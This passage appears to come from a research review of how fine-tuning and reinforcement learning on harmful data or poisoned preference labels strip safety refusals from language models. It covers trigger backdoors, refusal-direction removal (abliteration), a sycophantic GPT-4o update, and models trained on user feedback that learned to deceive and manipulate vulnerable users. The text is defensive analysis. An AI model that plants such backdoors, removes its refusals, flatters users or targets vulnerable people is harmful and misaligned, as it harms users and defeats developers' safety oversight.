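Results from ordinary, harmless fine-tuning also suggest that RL should do less damage than SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that RL better preserves a model's earlier abilities. The paper links forgetting to how far the model's answers on the new task move from those of the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Of the many models that can solve a task, on-policy RL tends to find one close to the starting model because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. SFT moves the model towards the demonstrations, however unusual they are for that model.

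Suppose the two-answer example has a third possible answer, so that the model refuses 99% of the time, complies in its own style 0.9% of the time, and complies in someone else's style 0.1% of the time. The demonstrations all use someone else's style, while the RL scorer gives both kinds of compliance the same reward. Both kinds of training continue until the model always complies.

| Training | Own style | Other style | KL from the starting model |
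|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| SFT on the other style | 0% | 100% | 6.9 |
| RL | 90% or more | 10% or less | 4.6 to 4.7 |
| SFT on the model's own compliant answers | 90% | 10% | 4.6 |

No model that always complies can have a KL below 4.6 here, so RL ends up almost as close to the starting model as possible. SFT on the other style makes the model comply and also changes its style, but only the first change was necessary for the attack. If the new style spreads to ordinary tasks, it could lower scores on tests such as GSM8K without removing the underlying ability. With real answers, the difference in KL between SFT and RL could be much larger, because unfamiliar wording adds to the KL at every token.

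Measurements by Liu and colleagues on Llama 3 agree with this account. The KL from the starting model on dangerous requests was 0.18 after SFT and 0.03 after RL, compared with 0.13 and 0.02 on ordinary requests. These must be averages per token, since raising the share of fully harmful answers from 1.8% to 96.9% requires a KL of at least 3.8 per answer. However, the SFT run used a learning rate ten times higher than the RL run, and they name large learning rates as one cause of SFT's larger shift. Their measurement therefore can't separate the effect of on-policy text from the effect of smaller updates.

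Preserving ability doesn't seem to have required an explicit KL penalty. The main RL runs had no penalty, and Llama 3's final accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 80.1% with a penalty in the loss and 79.8% with one in the reward. The penalty did protect refusals slightly, lowering attack success from 96.9% to 94.1% when it was in the loss and to 87.2% when it was in the reward.

The most direct test of this account would be SFT on harmful answers that the model wrote itself (the last row of the table). This would keep the text on-policy, or nearly so, but remove RL's negative weights. The main experiments in both studies lack this control. If the model kept its general ability as well as an RL model does, at the same learning rate and with the same number of updates, the source of the text would explain the difference. If it lost as much ability as a model trained on outside demonstrations,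 something else in RL would have to be the cause, such as the negative weights or the cap on each update.

The result would also affect the comparison of imitation with feedback. If the source of the training text determines whether a model keeps its abilities, then imitation could preserve them too, given different data. RL would still have a practical advantage, because it produces that data during training.

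### What happens to a model's reasoning

SFT and RL changed the chain of thought differently in the reasoning models that Liu and colleagues attacked. Before the attack, the chain of thought was about whether a request was ethical. After SFT, it was empty, probably because the demonstrations contained answers without reasoning. After RL, it was about how to fulfil the harmful request.

Huang and colleagues saw the same change in GPT-OSS-20B and found it surprising, because their scorer had rated only the final answers. A simple explanation is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight, including the reasoning tokens. When a refusal scores below the group average, training also makes the reasoning that led to it less likely.

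Reasoning still gave Qwen3 some protection. When the reward covered only the final answer, attack success was 69.7% with the chain of thought on and 91.5% with it off. Reasoning before the answer gives the model another chance to refuse, and a reward on the answer affects that reasoning only indirectly.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The harm scorers in these experiments reward willingness, but RL can also reward success at a dangerous task. Before OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it used RL to estimate how dangerous someone else could make them. Wallace and colleagues describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, mentioned earlier. They rewarded a model for doing biology and cybersecurity tasks well, so the training could add skill as well as remove refusals.

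Even so, the resulting model was less capable in these fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and the team judged that it added little to the risk from open-weight models already available. That conclusion applies to a 2025 model and the training OpenAI tried, so it doesn't set a limit on the risk from stronger models. OpenAI was looking for the worst case and decided that harmful demonstrations alone wouldn't be enough. Feng and colleagues cite this decision as a reason to study harmful RL more closely.

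### From harm scorers to human preferences

The rewards in these experiments came from models rather than from people comparing answers. Feng and colleagues used a harm classifier, and Liu and colleagues used a judge model. Liu and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although that term normally refers to rewards based on something a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

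Applying these results to RLHF is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one for the second stage, in which the language model learns to score well. The training process in that stage is the same whatever produces the scores, so a reward model that reliably ranks harmful answers above refusals should have much the same effect as a harm classifier. Developers usually keep a KL penalty in RLHF, but the Llama 3 results suggest that a penalty of ordinary size would offer only limited protection.

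The inference is much weaker for the first stage, in which the reward model learns from preference pairs. A harm classifier gives consistent scores on many subjects, but a reward model trained on reversed pairs might learn another difference between the two answers, such as length, since refusals are usually short. It would then reward long answers of any kind, and the language model could score well by writing long refusals. Raters also disagree, and honest labels on similar requests would raise the reward for refusing.

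## Harmful labels in a larger pool of feedback

Developers need so many preference labels that they rarely check each one. Some use public datasets, and others use customers' ratings from a chat service. A few harmful labels can enter such a pool even when the great majority are honest. In the two-answer example, compliance rises above its starting level only when more than half of the labels on similar requests favour it, so a small share of harmful labels does not raise it. Yet several experiments from 2023 and 2024 changed models' behaviour with 5% of the labels or fewer.

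*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) and *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) test attacks meant to make models give harmful answers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to produce longer answers, which cost users more, and also measures the side effects on safety. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is meant to make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compares 21 models under several attacks. Some of these attacks use a trigger, a word or phrase that the attacker adds to the poisoned requests. If the attack works, the model has a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until a user includes the trigger.

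| Study | Language models | Poisoned share | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B and 13B | 0.5–10%, with trigger | The 7B version prefers the safer answer 43% of the time at 0.5% and 28% at 5%, down from 73% | Backdoor appears at 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 5%, no trigger | Prefers the safer answer 69–70% of the time, about as before | Harmful answers rise from 7.4% to 9.9% or 13.7% |
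| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL (11B) | 1–5%, no trigger | Prefers the attacker's text to the raters' choice 88–90% of the time, up from 22–65% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Fu and colleagues | 21 models from 0.5B to 14B | 3% or 5%, with trigger | None (DPO) | At 3%, use of the attacker's chosen name rises by 1 to 82 points |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, all 7B | 0.1–5% with trigger, up to 50% without | None (DPO) | Backdoor at 4–5% with random pairs, at 0.5% with selected pairs |

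In the experiments on harmful answers, the poisoned pool was the safety training data, so the bad labels kept a model from becoming safe on some requests. Undoing the safety of a model that has already been trained to be safe may be harder, because further training also keeps it close to a reference model that refuses harmful requests.

### How a harmful label reaches the language model

Rando and Tramèr imagined a dishonest rater who writes dangerous requests, adds a trigger to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated this by altering part of a public Anthropic harmlessness dataset of about 42,500 preference pairs, then running the full RLHF process.

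Altering 212 pairs, 0.5% of the pool, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, it preferred the safer answer only 42.5% of the time. A reward model that reversed all its usual judgements would score about 27%, so the altered pairs moved it two-thirds of the way to full reversal. Without the trigger it scored 74.5%, slightly above the 73.1% of a reward model trained on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

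The language model was much harder to corrupt, and at both sizes the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the pairs were poisoned. This is partly because Rando and Tramèr reused the pool's requests for reinforcement learning, the second stage of RLHF. With 1% poisoning, only one request in a hundred contained the trigger, so the corrupted scores had little chance to affect training. The rater also has no control over what the model writes at this stage. With 3% poisoning, the attack failed after one pass over the requests but succeeded after two, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5%.

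More bad labels also widen the gap between the scores for harmful and safe answers. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of this gap, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, but the size does affect reinforcement learning.

The attack assumes that the developer reuses requests for reinforcement learning. If the developer used separate requests, the language model would not be trained on the trigger, and the backdoor might never spread beyond the reward model.

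### Local and overall share

The two-answer example and the backdoor experiments seem to conflict only if the poisoned share is measured over the whole pool. Nearly all the labels on requests that contain the trigger are bad, because honest raters don't use the trigger. Suppose a pool has 10,000 labels on dangerous requests and 300 of them are bad. With the settings of the two-answer example, the outcome depends on which requests those 300 labels are attached to.

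| Where the 300 bad labels fall | Bad share among similar requests | Compliance on those requests |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the pool | 3% | Practically 0% |
| All on one subject that has 400 labels | 75% | 99.8% |
| All on requests with a trigger that nobody else uses | 100% | 100% |

The overall share is 3% in every row. A backdoor is therefore consistent with the threshold, since the share of bad labels is far above it on the requests where they apply. The overall share still matters in practice, because a model needs enough examples to learn that the trigger makes a difference, and in RLHF the trigger must also appear during reinforcement learning.

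Fu and colleagues tried several triggers in an attack meant to make models mention Tesla. Mentions by Llama 3 8B rose by 97 percentage points with a rare code word and by 7 with "please". For Qwen-1.5-14B, the increases were 99 and 3 points. This gap fits the local-share explanation, because ordinary requests often contain "please" and their honest labels dilute the bad ones. But a rare word may also be an easier signal to learn, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

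Which requests count as similar depends on how the model generalises. In another test, Fu and colleagues attached honest labels to requests marked with the year 2022 or 2023 and bad labels to requests marked 2024 or 2025. Llama 3 8B's average helpfulness score was about 63 for the honest years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, though neither year appeared in the training data. The model had evidently grouped 2026 and 2027 with the poisoned years.

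Bad labels can also affect requests outside their target group. Wang and colleagues reversed labels only on questions beginning with "How". When they picked which of these labels to reverse at random, the rate of harmful answers to all other questions rose from 8.5% to 19.6%.

Without a trigger, an attacker who wants harmful answers to every kind of request has to reverse enough labels to outweigh the clean ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that this took far more poisoned labels than an attack with a trigger. On Mistral 7B, reversing a carefully chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%. They call even 25% impractical for a real attacker. At 50%, the clean and reversed labels cancel out, so, going by the two-answer example, the model should learn nothing about safety from the pool. Pathmanathan and colleagues scored each poisoned model against one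 trained on clean labels, so some of the harm they measured may reflect missing safety training rather than a new willingness to do harm.

Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded without a trigger, poisoning only 1% of one preference dataset. Their result is also consistent with the attacker's share of the relevant labels mattering more than the share of the whole dataset. Here the relevant labels are those on answers that praise the chosen company. Hardly any honest pair contains such praise, so nearly all of these labels came from the attacker. An attacker promoting harmful answers in a safety dataset lacks this advantage, because honest raters have already marked thousands of harmful answers as worse.

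### Where the effect grows

The effect shrank between the two stages in Rando and Tramèr's experiments but usually grew in those by Baumgärtner and colleagues. Baumgärtner and colleagues used several rounds of rejection fine-tuning, in which the reward model picked the best of 32 answers to each request. In most of their experiments, one round at least doubled the share of answers with the attacker's message. After three rounds on one of the two datasets, the message appeared in at least 95% of answers for all six attacks that promoted a company or group.

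Two features of the setup helped the attack. It used no trigger, so the model could earn the corrupted reward on every request. The team also put the attacker's answers into the SFT data, so the model already wrote such answers before the rounds began. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate from the successful attacks that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would need a language model that already produces the message more than 5.3% of the time.

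That figure may not apply to refusals, because harmful-reward RL succeeded on Llama 3 from a starting rate below 2%, with a scorer that also rewarded partial compliance. None of these studies measured whether a reward model trained on poisoned pairs would also reward partial compliance.

Negative messages were harder to plant than positive ones. In five attacks, no more than 3% of the final answers contained the criticism the attacker wanted, even after three rounds. A share of poisoned feedback that is enough for one aim can therefore be nearly useless for another.

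The effect also grows faster as the share of bad labels rises. Fu and colleagues fitted a curve in which the logarithm of the frequency of the attacker's chosen name rises linearly with the poisoned share. For Llama 3 8B and the name Tesla, the curve gives these values:

| Poisoned share | Answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Almost all of the increase in this curve comes between 3% and 5%, which seems to count against Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The fits are rough, though. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the corresponding curve gives 6% at a poisoned share of 3%, while the main experiment measured a rise of 65 points. Models also differed widely, and the differences didn't follow model size. At 3%, the average rise over four chosen names was under 1 point for Yi-1.5-9B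 and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B.

### Whether DPO is easier to poison than RLHF

DPO might be easier to poison than RLHF with PPO because it has no second stage in which the effect of harmful labels could fade. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that poisoning 0.5% of the labels is enough for DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO, but the 0.5% figure holds only when the attacker selects the pairs. After Llama 2 had trained for five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers it gave with the trigger present, on a scale from 1 to 5.

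| Poisoned share | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, poisoning 0.5% of the data had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%, and the rating rose only at 4%. That is close to the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for RLHF, and Pathmanathan and colleagues agree that DPO is no more vulnerable than RLHF to random poisoning.

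DPO skips RLHF's second stage and still resists small shares of harmful labels, so that stage can't be the only reason small shares fail. One possible reason is that DPO can learn the attacker's ranking without becoming likely to write the harmful answer, as may have happened in the earlier experiments with reversed pairs. Nobody has checked this here by measuring the implicit rewards at 0.5%.

To select the pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a copy of the model on the clean data and used it to find the labels that would do the most damage when reversed. An ordinary rater has neither the whole dataset nor such a copy. The most damaging pairs also differed between models, with almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two. The method was weaker on short training runs. After two passes through the data, reversing 0.5% of the labels gave a rating of 2.09 with selected pairs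 and 1.99 with random ones.

Rando and Tramèr had also tried selecting pairs by the gap between a clean reward model's scores, and found little benefit. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages protect it from such selection. But the two teams used different selection rules, so a better rule might work against RLHF as well. Weakening the KL penalty by lowering β also made the backdoor more effective in the DPO runs, which agrees with the two-answer example.

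### Harmful demonstrations at the same share

Only Rando and Tramèr directly compare RLHF with imitation at the same poisoned share. They took the pools that had produced a backdoor under RLHF, with 5% and 10% poisoning, and trained Llama 2 7B on the preferred answers with SFT alone. The trigger did not unlock harmful answers to new requests after SFT, but it did after RLHF, even on subjects absent from training. They conclude that RLHF causes the backdoor to generalize.

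In this comparison, poisoned feedback was therefore more dangerous than poisoned demonstrations. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training, since the RLHF models went through SFT on the same poisoned data before reinforcement learning. But Rando and Tramèr say the attack also works with clean SFT data, which makes this explanation less likely.

The dataset may matter more. Its raters often disagreed, and even a clean reward model picked the right answer only 73% of the time, so the harmful answer in a pair may be only slightly worse than the other. SFT trains the language model to copy that mildly harmful answer. A reward model learns how the answer the rater preferred differs from the other, and reinforcement learning can then move the language model further in that direction than any answer in the pool.

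This would also explain why a 5% share of openly harmful demonstrations did so much more damage in the earlier Gemma experiment. The rest of that data contained no dangerous requests, so the local share was also 100%, even though there was no trigger.

When bad and honest examples cover the same requests and there is no trigger, the two-answer example predicts the opposite, that a small share of bad demonstrations does more damage than the same share of bad labels. None of these studies ran both kinds of training on such a mixture.

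### Why a reward model's accuracy can mislead

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it prefers the better of two answers. Wang and colleagues measured how often the reward model preferred the safer answer, and how often a separate moderation model judged the final language model's answers harmful. All the poisoned versions below had 5% of their labels reversed to favour longer answers.

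| Labels used to train the reward model | Reward model prefers the safer answer | Language model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| Reversed at random among suitable pairs | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| Reversed pairs chosen to limit the effect on safety | 69.0% | 9.9% |
| The same, after removing the pairs with the highest loss | 69.9% | 12.0% |
| Reversed pairs chosen by length alone | 65.8% | 16.7% |
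| Reversed pairs chosen with the help of the moderation model | 65.4% | 8.3% |

With random reversal, harmful answers nearly doubled while the reward model's accuracy stayed the same. Of the two least accurate reward models, one produced the most harmful language model and the other produced one of the least harmful. Wang and colleagues say that higher safety accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to a safer model.

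They don't report the variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The 8.3% is also hard to interpret, because the moderation model that judged the answers also helped choose the pairs. But the basic problem is plausible. An accuracy test uses a fixed set of answers written by other models and weights every pair equally. Reinforcement learning favors whichever of the model's own answers score highest, so a small error in the reward model can have a large effect.

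In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a much closer relationship between the quality of a reward model and the safety of the language model trained with it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with six reward models of different quality and tested the results on three safety benchmarks. For both models and on every benchmark, the safety ranking of the trained models matched the ranking of the reward models by how well their scores fit clean safety labels. This measure uses the size of each score as well as the order, and the reward models differed more in quality than most of those in the earlier study. A large improvement in a reward model therefore probably makes the language model safer, but a change of a point or less in pairwise accuracy is weak evidence of a change in safety, especially if somebody may have tampered with the labels.

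### Errors by honest raters

Pan and colleagues studied harmful labels that arise without an attacker, because raters make mistakes, disagree about what is safe, or judge an answer on something other than safety. They argue that errors are more common on some answers than on others, whereas correction methods often assume that a label is equally likely to be wrong anywhere in the pool. If so, the local share of wrong labels matters here too.

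They worked with labels on single answers, like a thumbs-up, instead of pairs. For each answer, their method estimates μ, the chance that a good answer got a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad answer got a good one. It calibrates these estimates against a small set of checked labels. If L₁ is the reward model's loss when the label is "good" and L₀ its loss when the label is "bad", the method replaces them with

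corrected loss for a "good" label = ((1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

corrected loss for a "bad" label = ((1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose an answer is actually good, μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1. Raters record "good" 80% of the time and "bad" 20% of the time. If the estimates of μ and ν are right, averaging the two corrected losses with those weights gives exactly L₁, the loss with a correct label, so the errors cancel on average.

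To test this, Pan and colleagues added simulated errors to public datasets and kept 5% of the training labels clean. On a safety dataset, the reward model's fit to the true labels (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.65 without correction, 0.69 when the correction used a single error rate for the whole pool, and 0.80 when it used a rate for each answer. When they used the reward models for reinforcement learning, correction raised Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench from 0.67 to 0.79 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.52 to 0.70.

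These results show that correcting the labels helped, but not how much the errors had reduced safety, because the comparison includes neither a reward model trained on clean labels nor the language models' scores before training.

The correction would probably not remove a backdoor. It requires μ + ν to be less than 1, and on requests with a trigger both are close to 1. The checked labels would also be unlikely to include the trigger, so the method would have no data for estimating those rates.

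Experiments by Fu and colleagues support this doubt. Their backdoor lowered harmlessness by 22.7 points with ordinary DPO, and still lowered it by 19.4 points with a version of DPO designed for randomly reversed labels. The loss with IPO was smaller, at 15.9 points, possibly because IPO was meant to handle unanimous labels, and the labels on triggered requests are unanimous.

### When users' ratings become the reward

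Honest feedback can also make a model behave worse when it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

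A sycophantic model can still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account that GPT-4o stopped refusing dangerous requests. The case matters here because the feedback took effect without anyone having to reverse a label and without the new reward having to outweigh the old one.

Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and β is 0.1. RLHF then multiplies the odds of the honest answer over the flattering one by about 22,000. If users' ratings favour flattery by 0.8 points and the developer adds the two rewards, the honest answer still leads by 0.2 points, but training multiplies its odds by only about 7. A model that strongly favoured flattery before training might still favour it afterwards. OpenAI hasn't published the real reward weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

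The same could happen to refusals if users gave a thumbs-down to every refusal and the developer added those ratings to a safety reward. The size of the effect would depend on the weight of each reward and on how often users rate refusals of dangerous requests.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or harmful answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

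Harmful feedback was a tiny share of all feedback but a large share of the feedback from vulnerable users. The result resembles a backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by signs of vulnerability in the conversation. An average over all users would hide most of the damage. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers during training. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

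## What each kind of training changes in the model, and whether it can be undone

Two models that answer the same dangerous requests can differ in whether they still have internal signals that those requests are harmful. Attack success rate doesn't measure this difference, but it matters for repair, since a model that has kept these signals may need less retraining than one that has lost them.

### Two accounts of why refusals are easily lost

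Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. A model chooses each word based on the words before it, so it usually refuses after opening with an apology and complies after opening with agreement. If safety training changed little besides the opening, an attacker needs to change little else to undo it.

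Measurements in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* fit this account. In the five models tested, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from between 52% and 92% before harmful SFT to between 3% and 7% after it.

The second account concerns the model's internal activity. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), compared the average vector for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction r. Taking it out of a vector h leaves

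h − (h · r) r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and h is (3, 2), the result is (0, 2). The first number, which carried the refusal signal, becomes 0, and the second doesn't change. Applying the same operation to the model's weights stops the model from producing activations with any component along r. This edit, called abliteration, removes refusals without any training.

If one direction alone determined whether the model refuses, SFT and RL might both work by suppressing it, and the two attacked models would be very similar internally.

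### How later work has qualified both accounts

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute the weakness to the wording of refusals. They gave two safety-tuned models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers to harmless instructions and over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

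They then trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also gave them in reply to harmful requests outside the training set, so learning a stock refusal was much like learning any other stock sentence. In a test on four requests, the gradient had a size of 59 for the fixed refusal and 54 for the unrelated sentence, but only 7 for refusals written for the particular request. The SFT loss explains much of this gap, because its gradient is largest for text to which the model assigns a low probability.

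On this account, a stock refusal is an "outlier" that is easy to learn and just as easy to overwrite. To fix this, the team trained models on refusals that explain what is wrong with the request. Of nine variants, this method gave the lowest rate of harmful answers after further fine-tuning across three combinations of model and safety dataset. But the rates were still 59%, 61% and 70%, up from 29%, 35% and 11% beforehand, so stock wording can explain only part of the fragility. The further training was also SFT, so the experiment doesn't directly cover harmful feedback.

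Other work has qualified the idea of a single refusal direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes the internal signal that a request is harmful from the signal to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for these two signals differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1. A model could therefore lose the refusal signal while keeping the harmfulness signal.

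The direction also isn't in the same place in every model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) covers twelve models, made from three base models with four random seeds each for the later training. Removing each model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests. But the best single choice of layer and token position passed the selection tests in only five of the twelve models. In *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), Kabir and Tiganj note that earlier researchers found several independent directions involved in refusal.

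### Similar harmful answers from different models

Kabir and Tiganj most directly compare how SFT and RL change a model internally. They attacked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with harmful SFT, harmful-reward RL and abliteration. SFT and RL used 64 dangerous requests, and the RL reward followed the scoring method of Liu and colleagues. All three attacks brought the models close to the top of a 1-to-5 harm scale.

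The team then gave each model a dangerous request and asked it to judge whether the request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much harmful guidance it sought. The RL models gave much the same ratings as the original models, even though they complied with such requests when asked directly. The SFT models' ratings fell sharply. After abliteration, Llama's ratings stayed close to the original, while Qwen's fell, but by less than the SFT models' ratings.

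They also put an instruction to reflect on safety standards in front of each harmful request.

| Model | Harm score, asked directly | Harm score, told to reflect | Instruction-following test | Accepts invented names as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original | – | – | 68.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | 4.8 | 4.1 | 24.9% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5, RL | 5.0 | 1.0 | 66.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1, original | – | – | 60.3% | 16.0% |
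| Llama 3.1, SFT | 4.9 | 2.5 | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1, RL | 5.0 | 2.7 | 60.9% | 97.0% |

On Qwen, adding one instruction to reflect moved the RL model from fully harmful answers to refusals but hardly changed the SFT model. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that SFT models don't respond to such reflection because they have lost their internal awareness of safety violations. Their Llama results contradict this, since the SFT model's score fell by 2.4 points and the RL model's by 2.3.

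The loss of awareness is also uncertain, because the SFT models had become bad at following instructions in general. A model that can't follow an instruction to rate a request will give poor ratings even if it still represents the request as harmful. The problem is worst on Llama, where SFT cut the score on a grade-school mathematics test from 76.9% to 2.4% and on a programming test from 68.3% to zero. Liu and colleagues' SFT attack on the same Llama model did far less damage, so this fine-tuned version may be a poor example of what SFT does.

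Qwen is the better test case. Its SFT model still solved 74.6% of the mathematics problems, down from 83.8% before fine-tuning. On a separate set of requests, 54% of the SFT model's answers were both compliant and valid, almost the same as the RL model's 56%. Two similarly harmful models therefore responded very differently to the same prompt, although the loss of instruction-following complicates the explanation.

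Kabir and Tiganj also compared how each attacked model and its original internally represented the same harmful requests. The RL models stayed closest to the originals and differed mainly in later layers, while the SFT models differed most, with changes throughout the network. Putting the original refusal direction back largely restored refusals after abliteration, partly restored them after RL and had essentially no effect after SFT. The abliteration result is unsurprising because abliteration works by removing that direction.

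The RL models therefore seem to have kept much of the machinery for refusing but stopped using it. SFT changed more of the model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* similarly reports that harmful SFT rotated the direction representing harmfulness by an average of 54 degrees.

After RL, the attacked models also claimed to have carried out actions they had no means of performing, and they described invented people and things as if they were real. A harm score doesn't measure this side effect. It may have arisen because the reward favoured compliance over saying "I can't" for every training request. SFT raised acceptance of invented names about as much, but Kabir and Tiganj describe the SFT models' answers as often confused. Abliteration had a much smaller effect, and on Llama it slightly lowered the rate.

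It is still unclear how much of the internal difference comes from the training objective. RL reached high compliance quickly, but SFT did not, and training it longer to match RL's compliance damaged the model more. The two kinds of run therefore differed in learning rate and number of updates, and Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that this may explain part of SFT's broader change. They also ran each attack with only one random seed.

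### What the small divergence after RL means

Liu and colleagues also found that SFT changed Llama 3's outputs more than RL did, with a KL divergence on dangerous requests of 0.18 per token after SFT and 0.03 after RL. Neither the paper nor its appendices give the unit. "Per token" is an inference, because 0.03 is too small to be a per-answer figure when RL's rise in compliance requires at least 3.8 nats per answer (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

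An average divergence of 0.03 nats per token could come from a large change at one token or a small change at every token. Suppose RL changed only the first word of each answer, from one that leads to refusal to one that leads to compliance, and left every later word as likely as before. The first word would then account for all 3.8 nats, which averages to 0.03 per token in an answer of 127 tokens. The measured figure is therefore consistent with the explanation based on opening words if answers are about that long. Measuring the divergence at each position in the answer would distinguish the two possibilities.

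SFT changed the model more than its success rate required. Its lower rate of 84.3% requires a change of only about 3.0 nats per answer, but at 0.18 nats per token, the change over a 127-token answer is about 23 nats. Much of that probably comes from the wording of the demonstrations, which came from another model. SFT's change per token was six times the RL model's, but the totals per answer would be equal if the RL model's answers were six times as long.

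The figures therefore show that RL changed each word less on average, but it had a larger effect on whether the model refused, as measured by attack success.

Liu and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible answers.

| Llama 3 | Entropy on dangerous requests | Entropy on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.63 | 1.98 |
| After SFT | 2.96 | 2.36 |
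| After RL | 3.15 | 2.51 |

Entropy rose by about the same amount on ordinary requests, which the original model already answered, as on dangerous ones. The replacement of stock refusals with varied answers would raise entropy on dangerous requests, but it can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the methods to exploration during RL. However, their RL run also included a small explicit bonus for entropy, which SFT lacked. Without the bonus, the attack still succeeded 94.5% of the time, but they don't report that model's entropy, so the bonus may account for some or all of RL's lead.

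The team also added random changes to the weights and measured how often the resulting models failed to refuse. The original Llama 3 stayed safe over a wide range of changes. SFT shrank this range, and RL nearly eliminated it. But the RL model already complied with almost everything before these changes, which were unlikely to bring refusals back. The result therefore mostly reflects RL's higher attack success. It is weak evidence of how far the model had moved, so it doesn't contradict the small divergence.

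The model's written reasoning disappeared after SFT, while after RL it turned to serving the request. This also fits the idea that SFT teaches the model to copy a style and RL redirects what it already did. Liu and colleagues give examples of the empty reasoning but no counts.

### Whether the damage spreads to other behaviour

Both methods change how a model responds to kinds of dangerous request it wasn't trained on. In the 2023 experiments, SFT on a few subjects removed refusals on subjects left out of the training data. Kabir and Tiganj found the same with RL. They trained each model on eight requests from a single category, such as deception or violence, and the models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for harm across 16 categories. The models trained on privacy requests were the only clear exception.

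A larger concern is that the model might become malicious even when nobody asks for anything dangerous. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested both SFT and RL. For SFT, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests answered with incorrect advice in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For RL, they trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Both methods produced broad misalignment,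 while training on correct advice did not.

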